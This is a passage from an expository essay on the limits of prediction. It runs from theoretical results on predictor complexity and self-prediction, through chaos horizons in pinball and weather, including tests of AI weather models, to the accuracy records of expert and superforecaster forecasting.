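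Legg also showed that a predictor with complexity slightly above n is enough. The predictor stores the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever. It runs all programs of that length until this many have printed enough output, then predicts with one that matches the outcomes so far. Eventually only the programs that print forever can produce enough output, so the right program is always among those it chooses from.

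The theorem sets a minimum complexity for powerful predictors. This is an obstacle to writing one in a few lines, but less of an obstacle for systems that get their complexity from training data. For example, Qwen3-14B, the language model in Greene's compression test, has 14 billion parameters, which take up 224 billion bits when stored at 16 bits each.

Legg's paper also shows that a single short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program computes the nth outcome within 2ⁿ steps, for every n beyond some point. A sequence that requires a complex predictor must therefore exceed this limit infinitely often. For the hundredth outcome, the limit is about 10³⁰ steps, which would take a machine performing 10¹⁸ steps a second about 40,000 years. Few processes that anyone will observe are likely to be this slow to compute. However, the short predictor is useless in practice because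 it tries all programs up to a certain length.

### Could an agent know it had reached its limit?

Suppose an agent has found a 600,000-bit program that reproduces everything it has observed, and it cannot find a shorter one. To show that it has found all the structure in its data, it would have to prove that no much shorter program reproduces the data. Chaitin's theorem rules this out, because 600,000 bits is far above the threshold above which such proofs are impossible.

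The proof uses a program that searches through all the proofs in a formal system until it finds one showing that some string has a complexity above n, and then prints that string. Suppose the rules of the system and the search instructions take 2,000 bits. Writing down n takes only a few more, so for n = 2,100 the whole program might have 2,030 bits. If the system proves only true statements, the search never succeeds, because success would mean that a program of 2,030 bits had printed a string that no program of 2,100 bits or fewer can print.

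An agent can therefore prove that it has not reached its limit, by finding a shorter program, but it cannot prove that it has. It may still have good reason to think so. For example, an agent that knows its data came from a fair coin can be almost certain that no much shorter program exists, but it has to learn that the coin is fair from something other than the data, such as the physics of coin tossing. A finite search would settle whether any shorter program reproduces the data within an hour of computing, but it would involve up to 2⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ programs.

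Legg used a proof like Chaitin's to reach a similar result about predictors. For any formal system, once n is large enough, the system cannot prove that any particular program learns to predict all sequences of complexity up to n. Legg estimates that this happens at about 1,000 bits for reasonable systems, and concludes that mathematics cannot discover very powerful predictors. That is true if discovering a predictor requires proving that it works on every sequence in the class. Engineers usually have no such proof for the systems they train, and test them on examples instead.

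Neither result makes an agent less capable. An agent that has reached its limit predicts equally well whether or not it knows this, although an agent that doesn't know may waste effort looking for improvements.

### Predicting oneself

Another group of proofs concerns predictors whose forecasts affect what they are forecasting. Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a predictor could not fully predict itself, even under classical physics. According to Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Popper saw both a physical obstacle and a logical one derived from Gödel. Once another system learns the predictor's forecast, that system's behaviour depends on the predictor's, so the predictor has to forecast its own behaviour as well.

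The neuroscientist Donald MacKay gave a more everyday version in *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*. He imagines an observer who knows everything about your brain and predicts whether you will choose porridge or prunes for breakfast. If the observer shows you the prediction, reading it changes your brain, so the calculation no longer applies. If the observer recalculates to allow for this change, reading the new prediction changes your brain in a different way, and so on. The problem doesn't arise if the observer never tells you the prediction. In *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (1970), MacKay says such predictions have a different truth-value for the person choosing than for onlookers.

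MacKay's regress can end, because some forecasts remain correct after they are announced. Suppose a traffic service announces what share of drivers will take a bypass, and some drivers avoid it if they expect it to be busy. If the service announces a share a, the share who take it is 0.6 − 0.5a. Announcing 60% brings only 30% of drivers, and announcing 30% brings 45%, but announcing 40% brings exactly 40%. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, makes a similar objection to earlier informal arguments and points to control theory, where engineers routinely allow for a prediction's effect on the outcome.

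The regress has no such solution if someone builds a device to contradict any forecast it is given. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a physical version of Putnam's recipe, a box that flashes red when told it will flash green, and green when told it will flash red. Anyone could build one, and its behaviour is deterministic. Yet no predictor can correctly tell the box what it will do, however much the predictor knows or however fast it computes.

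But the predictor can still know what will happen. It can work out that the box will flash red after hearing "green", and write this down where the box cannot read it. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) suggests putting the prediction in a sealed envelope, and concludes that arguments from self-reference cannot rule out one agent predicting another. Ismael gives a different reason why no predictor inside the universe could foresee everything. Nothing travels faster than light, so what happens here one second from now may depend on events up to 300,000 kilometres away that no one here can yet have observed.

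A predictor that must assign probabilities to statements about its own predictions can limit its loss. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) studies logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them over time. A logical inductor learns to describe its own probabilities accurately. For a statement that is true only if the algorithm gives it a probability below 50%, the algorithm's answers converge to 50%. It then loses about 1 bit on each such statement, as it would on a fair coin.

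None of these arguments shows that an agent can't predict what would happen if it chose porridge and what would happen if it chose prunes, and those predictions are all it needs to choose between them.

### Two predictors in one universe

Wolpert (2007) generalized the argument about self-prediction in *Physical limits of inference*. Wolpert defines an inference device by the question we set it and the yes-or-no answer it gives, both of which are physical facts about the universe that contains the device. The device can infer a quantity, such as tomorrow's weather, if for each possible value it can be set up to say correctly whether the quantity has that value. The answer must be right in every possible history of the universe consistent with that set-up.

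The first theorem is that every device has some quantity it cannot infer. Suppose we ask a device to predict whether the slip of paper on which it prints its answer will read "no". If it prints "yes", the slip will read "yes", so the answer is wrong. If it prints "no", the slip will read "no", so the answer is wrong again. A second device might answer correctly, but if we link the two and treat them as one device, the pair will fail on a question about its own combined answer.

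The second theorem is that two devices that we can set up independently cannot each infer the other's answers. We ask one device, Bob, whether the other, Alice, will answer "yes", and we ask Alice whether Bob will answer "no". Bob is right only if their answers are the same, and Alice is right only if they are different, so they cannot both be right. In any group of such devices, at most one can infer the answers of all the others.

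These proofs don't depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or limits on computing power. Wolpert points out that they hold even in a finite universe where signals can travel faster than light. In this sense Laplace's all-knowing intellect is impossible, at least if it is part of the universe.

A device that fails on questions about its own answer could still be right about every eclipse, epidemic and election, so the theorems are less restrictive than they may sound. The second theorem matters more in practice, because agents often try to outguess each other. A striker and a goalkeeper, however intelligent, cannot both be certain to predict the other. But the one who predicts better will win more often, so both still have reason to improve.

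### Incompleteness and chaos together

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, combines two well-known limits and draws conclusions about intelligent systems. One is Gödel's theorem that a consistent formal system capable of arithmetic, with rules a computer can follow, leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. The other is chaos, in which small errors in the starting state grow exponentially at a rate λ, the Lyapunov exponent. If an agent knows the starting state to within ε and can tolerate an error of δ, its prediction horizon is about

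T = (1/λ) ln(δ/Cε),

where C is a constant that depends on the system.

The paper's main proposition is that an agent with computable reasoning cannot compute its own maximum prediction horizon for arbitrary chaotic environments. Ganguly suggests that this may help explain why "long-horizon reasoning and self-verification inevitably degrade, even for highly capable systems".

The word "arbitrary" is essential because the agent can use the formula in many particular environments. For example, one rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole part. Errors double at each step, so λ is ln 2 and C is 1. An agent that knows the starting number to within a millionth and tolerates an error of 0.1 can calculate that its predictions will stay within that tolerance for about 16 steps.

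Ganguly only sketches a proof for the general case, and the sketch has gaps. Ganguly relates the question to the halting problem, Turing's question of whether a program ever stops, but a proof would have to show that an agent that could compute its horizon could also solve the halting problem. By the paper's formula, the error exceeds the tolerance after time T, so if λ and C are known, there are only finitely many steps to check. The halting problem is hard because there is no such limit on the steps to check.

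The appeal to Gödel has a similar weakness. The claim that errors stay small on every path covers infinitely many cases. Some claims of this kind are unprovable, but others are easy to prove, such as the claim that no even number above 2 is prime. A careful version of the proposition may well be true, since someone could build an environment whose horizon depends on whether a hidden computer ever stops. That version would show that no single method works for every environment.

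The conclusion about intelligent systems would not follow even from that version. An agent that cannot calculate its horizon exactly can estimate it by comparing its past forecasts with what happened. Reasoning also doesn't have to behave like a chaotic system. A computer can do a million additions without accumulating error, because each one is exact, and someone writing a long proof can go back and correct a mistake. Ganguly describes the comparison with language models as illustrative rather than empirical, and the paper reports no measurements of how errors accumulate in reasoning.

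### Worst cases and averages

Putnam's sequence and Wolpert's question are each designed to defeat a particular predictor. Li and Teng show how much it matters whether we consider such worst cases or the average. They study predictors that only approximate the ideal mixture, as any trained system would. Let η be the approximation's total extra log loss over a whole sequence, in bits, averaged over sequences weighted by their probability under the mixture.

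In the worst environment of complexity K, the extra squared error can reach about η · 2^K. With an η of 1 bit and a complexity of 20 bits, that is about a million. For example, the mixture could give a certain opening series of outcomes a one-in-a-million chance. A predictor could then be altered to assign a 50% chance to each of the next million outcomes after that opening. This change adds at most 1 bit of loss on average, because the opening almost never occurs. But in an environment that always begins this way and is otherwise perfectly predictable, the altered predictor does no better than guessing for a million outcomes.

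If we instead average over all environments according to their weights, the extra error is only about as large as η. Li and Teng think this helps explain why language models do well on broad benchmarks but can fail badly on rare tasks. It also gives a reason to add training data for important tasks that would otherwise be rare. If no environment is more than C times as likely in use as in training, the extra error from the approximation grows at most roughly in proportion to C.

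These theorems don't show which environments a real agent will meet. The world may be easier to predict than the worst case, since nothing in nature has to contradict a predictor. It may also be much harder for an agent with limited time than the proofs about unlimited computation suggest. Pseudorandom generators, for example, are simple by Solomonoff's standard but unpredictable in practice. Sterkenburg concludes that every real learning method must make restrictive assumptions, and that it is more useful to study which data suit those assumptions than to approximate a universal predictor. For physical systems such as the weather, researchers can measure how quickly errors grow and how far ahead forecasts remain useful.

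## Measurements of physical systems

Nobody can measure the starting state of a physical system without some error. If the system is chaotic, that error limits how far ahead anyone can predict it, even with perfect knowledge of its laws. *Predictability*, by Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, credits the mathematician Henri Poincaré with the point that long-range prediction works only if the laws don't amplify the initial error too quickly.

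### The prediction horizon

In a chaotic system, a small error that starts at δ₀ typically grows after a time t to about

δ(t) = δ₀ e^(λt),

where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. Suppose a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches a size Δ. Setting δ(T) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives λT = ln(Δ/δ₀). This leads to Ganguly's formula for the prediction horizon, without the constant C:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

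Better measurement makes δ₀ smaller, but how long a forecast stays useful depends only on the logarithm of δ₀. If errors double every day, halving the initial error adds one day of useful forecasts, however small the error already is. Measuring ten times as precisely adds 3.3 days, and a thousand times as precisely adds 10. A smaller λ would help far more, but λ is a property of the system and the forecaster can't change it.

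The formula assumes that the forecaster knows the laws exactly. Boffetta and colleagues add that the Lyapunov exponent strictly applies only to infinitely small errors followed over a very long time. Over a short time, the growth rate can vary with the starting state, and larger errors may grow at a different rate from small ones.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, applies this reasoning to a simplified pinball machine. Three disks of radius R stand at the corners of an equilateral triangle on a flat, frictionless board, with a gap of L between any two. A ball bounces between them without losing speed. According to Chalkdust's *Chaotic scattering*, the physicist Pierre Gaspard and the chemist Stuart Rice were the first to analyse this arrangement in detail.

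1. The ball heads for a point a distance b to the side of a disk's centre. It hits the disk at an angle θ to the surface's perpendicular, where b = R sin θ.
2. It bounces off at the same angle on the other side, so the angle between its incoming and outgoing paths is 2θ.
3. A second ball on a parallel path, a tiny distance db to the side, hits at an angle that differs by dθ, where db = R cos θ dθ. After the bounce, the two paths spread apart at an angle of 2dθ.
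4. The balls travel at least a distance L to the next disk. By then they are at least 2L dθ apart, which equals (2L/(R cos θ)) db. Since cos θ is never more than 1, this is at least (2L/R) db.

With disks of radius 2 cm set 5 cm apart, 2L/R is 5, so an error in the ball's position grows at least fivefold per bounce. Suppose we know the position to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres. After 12 bounces the error has grown by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball predicted to hit the middle of a disk could miss it.

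The Lyapunov exponent here is ln 5, or 1.61 per bounce, so measuring ten times as precisely extends the prediction by ln 10/ln 5, or about 1.4 bounces.

| Initial uncertainty | Comparable to | Bounces until it reaches 2 cm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁴ m | The width of a hair | 3.3 |
| 10⁻⁶ m | A bacterium | 6.2 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ m | An atom | 11.9 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ m | A proton | 19.0 |

Fivefold growth is a cautious estimate, because step 4 ignores that the two paths are already spreading apart when they arrive at the second and later bounces. For a ball travelling straight back and forth between two disks, the exact factor is about 6.9, and atomic precision lasts only ten bounces.

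Heninger argues that nobody could do better than atomic precision because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which states that the uncertainty in an object's position multiplied by the uncertainty in its momentum is at least ħ/2, where ħ is about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Measuring the ball's sideways position more precisely makes its sideways velocity less certain, and the ball may drift before it reaches the first disk. The best compromise leaves a total uncertainty of about √(ħt/m), where m is the ball's mass and t is the time it takes to reach the disk.

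The quantum limit on the starting precision is more than ten million times smaller than the atom's width that Heninger used. For an 80-gram ball that reaches the first disk in a twentieth of a second, the formula gives about 8 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres. Correcting the figure adds only ten bounces to the prediction horizon, bringing it to about 22. In practice, the thermal motion of the atoms in the ball and disks would limit precision long before the quantum limit did.

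Treating the ball as a quantum object doesn't help either. Heninger explains that its wave function, which gives the probability of finding it in each place, spreads out at the same rate as the error in the ordinary calculation. A bounce or two after the horizon, the wave function covers the whole machine. On the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics, nothing before then determines where the ball will be found. No amount of intelligence can supply this missing information, and Heninger concludes that the limit applies to a superintelligence too. However, the limit is for a ball that nobody touches after launch, and real players can redirect the ball with flippers.

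### Why the weather may have a finite limit

The horizon formula allows forecasts of any length if the initial error is small enough. But in 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere's prediction horizon would stay finite even if the initial error shrank towards zero.

The argument depends on eddies, the swirls of air that range from storm systems thousands of kilometres across down to gusts. Errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large ones, and they spread to larger eddies as they grow. Suppose an error takes one day to spread from eddies 200 km across to eddies of 400 km. In turbulence of the kind found at these scales, each halving of size multiplies the time by about 0.63. The step from 100 km to 200 km then takes 0.63 days, the step before it 0.40 days, and so on. The total for all the steps, however small the eddy we start from, is

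1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + … = 2.7 days.

Observing ever smaller eddies adds ever shorter steps, so the forecast for the 400 km eddies never extends beyond 2.7 days.

Whether the sum is finite depends on how the atmosphere's energy is divided between large and small eddies. Zhang, Sun and colleagues explain in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* that Lorenz found a finite limit if energy falls off more slowly than the inverse cube of the wavenumber (the number of waves that fit into a given distance). If it falls off faster, the prediction horizon may be unlimited. In the real atmosphere, energy follows roughly the inverse cube at large scales but falls off more slowly below about 400 km, so Lorenz's argument for a finite limit applies at those smaller scales.

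The same idea works with the size of the error instead of the size of the eddy. If the growth rate λ(δ) depends on the size of the error, then the horizon, as *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* shows, is the integral of d ln δ/λ(δ) from the initial error δ₀ to the tolerable error Δ. With a constant λ this is the earlier formula. For turbulence, *Predictability in the large* derives a growth rate proportional to 1/δ² and confirms it in simulations of a simplified model. Writing λ(δ) = A/δ² gives

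T = (Δ² − δ₀²)/2A.

Even with no initial error, T is only Δ²/2A. A forecaster whose initial error is a tenth of the tolerable error gets 99% of that. Strictly, the error growth rate stops rising once errors are small enough, so reducing the initial error further can still lengthen T very slightly.

### Estimates from physics-based models

The two-week figure is older than Lorenz's argument. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and others, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. They also note that Lorenz's 1969 model left out important processes, including those that produce mid-latitude storms, and that Lorenz later accepted this criticism. The model illustrates why a limit might exist but is a poor guide to how long it is.

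Zhang and colleagues made a more realistic estimate with the 9-km model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They ran groups of ten forecasts from six dates in December 2015 and June 2016. The starting states within each group differed by as much as the real uncertainty about the current weather in one set of forecasts, and by a tenth of that in another. All forecasts in a group used the same model, so any divergence came from the starting states.

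Forecasts whose starting states differed by realistic amounts took 10 to 12 days to become about as different from each other as randomly chosen weather. With the smaller differences, this took 14 to 15 days. In one example, two 15-day forecasts with nearly identical starting states ended up about as different from each other as the first was from the real weather, and both missed a cold spell in northern Europe. The small errors first appeared in areas of rain and spread throughout the middle latitudes within three days.

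To see what still smaller errors would do, Zhang and colleagues fitted the equation

dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε),

where ε is the error as a share of its maximum. The α term is ordinary exponential growth. The β term represents errors arriving from small-scale processes such as thunderstorms, and it makes the total error grow even when ε is zero. According to the fitted curve, reducing the initial error far below a tenth of today's level would extend forecasts by only hours or minutes.

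The limit on weather prediction depends on the size of the weather system. It was under 3 days for systems smaller than 200 km, under 5 days for those smaller than 400 km and under 10 days for those smaller than 1,000 km. Errors grew similarly in a pair of forecasts from an American model with a 3-km grid.

Žagar and Szunyogh objected to the methods of these experiments, including the treatment of model error. Sun (2020) answered in *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* that model error is irrelevant to the limit that would remain with a perfect model. Because the experiments compare a model with itself, this answers the objection only if errors grow in the model as they do in the real atmosphere. Other studies of this type, which Vonich and Hakim cite, found somewhat longer limits, of about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in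 the tropics.

### Choosing the starting state with hindsight

Since about 2022, neural networks trained on past weather have matched or beaten the best physics-based models on many measures, while using a tiny fraction of the computing power. Researchers can also use these networks to calculate how each number in the starting state affects the forecast error many days later. Vonich and Hakim used this method to look for starting states that would have produced much better forecasts.

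Vonich and Hakim tested GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, on 732 starting times in 2020, a year outside its training data. For each one, they ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather over the next 14 days, adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated this hundreds of times. The adjustments were about as large as the normal uncertainty in starting-state data. They reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every forecast. For 61 of the dates, Vonich and Hakim made the adjustments using 32 days of weather and more precise arithmetic. Those forecasts stayed above the usual threshold of skill, a correlation of 0.6 with the real pattern, for 27.5 days.

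If two weeks were a strict limit, no starting state should have produced skilful forecasts for so long. The method can't be used to forecast, because it requires knowing the weather in advance. It also adjusted 10.8 million numbers, and some of the adjustments may have cancelled out GraphCast's own errors instead of correcting the estimate of the atmosphere's starting state. Vonich and Hakim tested for this by giving the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, a network with a different design. The adjustments reduced the error at four days by 62% in GraphCast but only 21% in Pangu-Weather.

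A follow-up makes the 30-day result look weaker. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, left the starting state alone and used the same hindsight to adjust GraphCast, with a separate correction for each of 36 dates. Over ten days, adjusting the starting state reduced the error by 79%, adjusting the model by 76%, and adjusting both by 80%. So we can't tell from the improvement whether the starting state or the model was wrong to begin with.

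They then tested changes to the starting state in Pangu-Weather as well, and accepted a change only if it improved both models' forecasts. GraphCast's gain from changing the starting state alone fell from 79% to 31%, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 14% to 21%. Even these gains may be overestimates, since the two models could share errors. *The physics of AI weather models* (Craig, Selz and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that AI weather models represent the atmosphere in similar ways despite their different designs.

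When Vonich and Hakim let the correction to GraphCast change every day, the error fell by 87%, but the risk of fitting the correction to one particular stretch of weather grew. They now say they are less sure that the 30-day forecasts show that the atmosphere itself has a longer predictability limit.

### Do AI weather models reproduce the butterfly effect?

Meteorologists call the rapid growth and spread of tiny errors the butterfly effect. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023), Selz and Craig found no sign of it in Pangu-Weather. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), they extended the test to six AI models, using starting states that differed by a thousandth of today's uncertainty.

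In a physics-based model with a 2.5-km grid, the energy of the differences grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. Coarser versions of the same model, which needed little enough computing power to run for 45 days, gave a limit of 12 to 13 days. Pangu-Weather and the much larger Aurora showed no fast early growth. Taken literally, their results imply that forecasts could extend indefinitely if the starting data were good enough. GraphCast and three other models showed faster early growth, but it came from rounding errors and other numerical noise and had no connection to rain. In two of these models, the growth disappeared when Selz and Craig used an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip.

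*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts. It compared 50 forecasts from each model with forecasts from ECMWF's physics-based system, all from a single date. Errors spread to larger scales as expected, but the models still had trouble reproducing the fast growth at small scales.

Training data may explain both this failure and the models' accuracy. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, point out that the data leave out small, fast processes. A network can learn the average effect of thunderstorms on large weather systems without simulating individual storms, so it avoids the rapid errors that come with them. They tested this on Pangu-Weather, whose four networks step forward 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours at a time, respectively. With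 24-hour steps, forecasts were skilful for 9.3 days and tiny errors grew slowly. With 1-hour steps, tiny errors grew much as they do in a physics-based model, but forecasts were skilful for only 2.0 days.

The same trade-off appeared in a set of equations that Lorenz designed as a toy model of the atmosphere, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, had about a seventh of the forecast error of networks given the full data. Their errors also grew about eight times more slowly than errors in the true system.

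Slow error growth inside an AI model is weak evidence about the atmosphere. A model that always forecast the average weather for the date would show no error growth, because every starting state would give the same forecast, but it would have no skill. Vonich and Hakim suggest another reading, in which small-scale errors affect large weather systems only weakly and the AI models' insensitivity to them is realistic. Their long forecasts matched real weather, which is better evidence than comparing a model with itself, but it is hard to know how much of the match came from hindsight. Two weeks still seems the best estimate of the limit for predicting day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes, though it could perhaps be a week longer.

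### Forecasting a climate

Beyond the horizon, we can still forecast how often different outcomes will happen. The previous section gave a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. If we know the starting number to within a millionth, then after 30 steps we have no idea where the number is. But for almost any starting number, it will spend a tenth of its time between 0 and 0.1, and likewise for every other tenth.

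Climate forecasts predict average conditions over long periods. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. That difference depends on the amount of sunlight, so errors in today's weather data don't affect the forecast. Scientists can similarly estimate how more carbon dioxide would change average temperatures decades ahead. These estimates are uncertain for other reasons, such as future emissions and the behaviour of clouds, but the two-week limit on daily weather forecasts doesn't apply to them.

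Zhang and colleagues note that forecasts of probabilities, or of slow and large-scale patterns, can remain useful for longer than two weeks. One study that Vonich and Hakim cite found that forecasts combining many runs had skill up to about 23 days ahead.

Accuracy on one kind of question doesn't guarantee accuracy on another. Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that AI models trained on the output of climate simulations can closely reproduce the simulations' main statistics. But some simple data-driven models with missing variables mispredict how a system responds when outside conditions change, and that response is what people usually want from a climate forecast.

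### How much of today's error is avoidable?

According to Zhang and colleagues, ECMWF's single best forecasts are useful for about 10 days, up from 7 days thirty years earlier. That is a gain of about one day per decade. Hurricane forecasts have improved at nearly the same rate. By 2016, the average error in a storm's predicted position five days ahead was smaller than the two-day error had been in 1990.

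If the limit is about two weeks, weather forecasts could still be extended by three to five days. Gaining all of those days would require a nearly perfect model and starting data with a tenth of the current error. Zhang and colleagues estimate that cutting this error by 20% would add one day and cutting it by half would add two. Penn State, where Zhang worked, expected the full gain to take decades.

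The avoidable share of the error depends on how far ahead we forecast. In the ECMWF experiments, the smaller initial errors took three to four days to grow to the size of today's initial errors. A forecast for three or four days ahead could therefore become about as accurate as today's estimate of the current weather, and a ten-day forecast about as accurate as today's forecast for six or seven days. At 15 days, almost none of the error in forecasting a particular day's weather is avoidable. Thunderstorm forecasts have much less room for improvement.

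Errors grow at very different rates in different physical systems. The orbits of the planets are chaotic too, but errors in predicting them take millions of years to become large, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. Many other systems, such as a well-built bridge under a normal load, don't amplify small errors at all. We therefore can't infer how predictable a chemical reaction is from a limit of 12 bounces or two weeks. Even in a chaotic system, someone who can intervene along the way faces a different problem from someone who can only watch.

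Researchers can calculate a limit to prediction for pinball and the weather because they know the equations, at least approximately. They have no comparable equations for elections, wars or the decisions of a company's management. The best evidence about how predictable those are comes from comparing people's past forecasts with what happened.

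## Records of forecasts about people and politics

If someone achieves a certain average error over many questions, the lowest possible average error on those questions is no higher than that, but it could be much lower. A group's failure is therefore weak evidence of a limit to prediction if other people with the same information did better.

### Tetlock's study of experts

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts of the cold war disagreed about almost everything. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock responded by asking experts for predictions that could be checked, then waiting for the outcomes. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) count about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts in *Forecasting Tournaments*, on subjects such as emerging markets and the risk of war between states. Tetlock published the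 results in 2005 in his book *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts had done barely better than random guessing, and they were overconfident.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, points out that simple rules in the study, such as assuming that a recent trend will continue, beat all the groups of human experts, and that formal statistical models did better still. Anyone can extrapolate a trend from past figures, so at least some of the experts' error was avoidable, although many readers concluded from the study that politics is close to unpredictable.

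The study also did little to motivate its experts to do their best. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that it held no formal competition, and that Tetlock had to promise anonymity to persuade wary professionals to take part.

### The Good Judgment Project

The next test was a competition run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. IARPA paid five university teams to forecast world events as accurately as they could. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) describe the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*. The project collected over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 events. One early question was who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012.

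IARPA scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened:

Brier score = Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where fᵢ is the probability given to outcome i, and oᵢ is 1 if that outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't. In an example from Tetlock's slides *How much better can we get*, a forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. Saying 50% always scores 0.50. Lower is better, and the worst possible score is 2. Like log loss, the Brier score rewards honest probabilities and has a floor above zero when the outcome is uncertain. For the 70% coin, the floor is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.42.

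The project randomly assigned volunteers to different working conditions, so it could measure what made them more accurate. Tetlock and colleagues estimate that about an hour of training in probability improved accuracy by about 10%, and so did working in teams or prediction markets instead of alone. Each year the project put the top 2% of its forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams.

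The largest gain, about 35%, came from the way the project combined forecasts. It averaged them on a scale of odds and usually pushed the result towards 0% or 100%. This push can help when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose three people start at 50%, each finds a separate piece of evidence, and each ends up at 70%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they give odds of (7/3)³, or 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. If all three had read the same news story, the right answer would still be 70%. The best adjustment therefore depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. One expert told Kokotajlo that later data suggest the adjustment's success in the tournament was a fluke.

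IARPA wanted teams to beat the combined forecast of a control group by 20% in the first year and by 50% in the fourth. According to Kokotajlo, the Good Judgment Project beat it by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, so luck alone doesn't explain who the best forecasters were.

One result bears directly on whether the earlier failures marked a limit. Kokotajlo quotes a finding from Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting* (2015): over the four years, superforecasters were more accurate 300 days before an outcome than regular forecasters were 100 days before. On the same set of questions, this gives a chain of inequalities:

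floor at 100 days ≤ floor at 300 days ≤ superforecasters' error at 300 days < regular forecasters' error at 100 days.

Someone forecasting an event 100 days ahead can know everything that was known at 300 days, plus 200 days of news, and extra information never raises the lowest achievable error on average. The superforecasters were more accurate at 300 days than the regular forecasters were at 100, so some of the regular forecasters' error was avoidable.

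The questions still open 300 days before an outcome may differ from those open at 100 days, which slightly weakens the chain. Karvetski (2021), in *Superforecasters*, avoids this problem by comparing forecasts made on the same question on the same day. The paper comes from Good Judgment Inc, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, and covers 108 questions over six years. Superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.166, compared with 0.259 for members of the public on the company's open site. Superforecasters were better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, and their stated probabilities were closer to the actual frequencies. They also varied less among themselves.

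Combining the superforecasters' predictions reduced the error further, to 0.146. So even they had avoidable error as individuals, and the floor for these questions is at most 0.146, though these results don't show how much lower it is. Sotala's 2016 paper similarly uses superforecasters as evidence that there is room above ordinary human performance.

### Predicting individual lives

Another kind of test is to give many researchers the same data and see whether any of them can predict much more accurately than the rest. The sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues did this in the Fragile Families Challenge, reported in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020). The data came from a study that had followed 4,242 families with children born in large American cities around 2000. It included 12,942 variables for each family, collected between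 the child's birth and age nine.

The task was to predict six outcomes at age 15. Two of them were the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers released the outcomes for half of the families, and 160 teams used them to build models. The organisers then tested the models on families whose outcomes the teams had never seen, using

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

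where y is the true outcome, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average outcome in the training data. A model that always predicts the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

The best models reached an R² of about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error was only 11% smaller than it would have been if the model had predicted the average for everyone, and an R² of 0.05 means it was 2.5% smaller. The organisers also built a simple model with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and the outcome itself or something close to it at age nine. The best of the complex models, with thousands of variables available, did only slightly better.

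The teams used many different methods but made similar mistakes. For each outcome, even the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the truth. This suggests that the dataset limited how accurate the predictions could be, because if one of the usual methods could have done much better with it, some team would probably have done so.

But agreement can't prove that a limit has been reached. Everyone who lacks the sensor from the coin example will agree on 70%, but someone with the sensor will do better. All the teams also had to learn from the same 2,121 families, which is very few for so many variables. The 12,942 variables form about 84 million pairs. Even if no pair had any real connection to a child's grades, about 350 would show a correlation of 0.1 or more with grades by chance. The teams couldn't tell a real pattern of that strength from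 these chance ones, although it might be easy to find with data on a million families.

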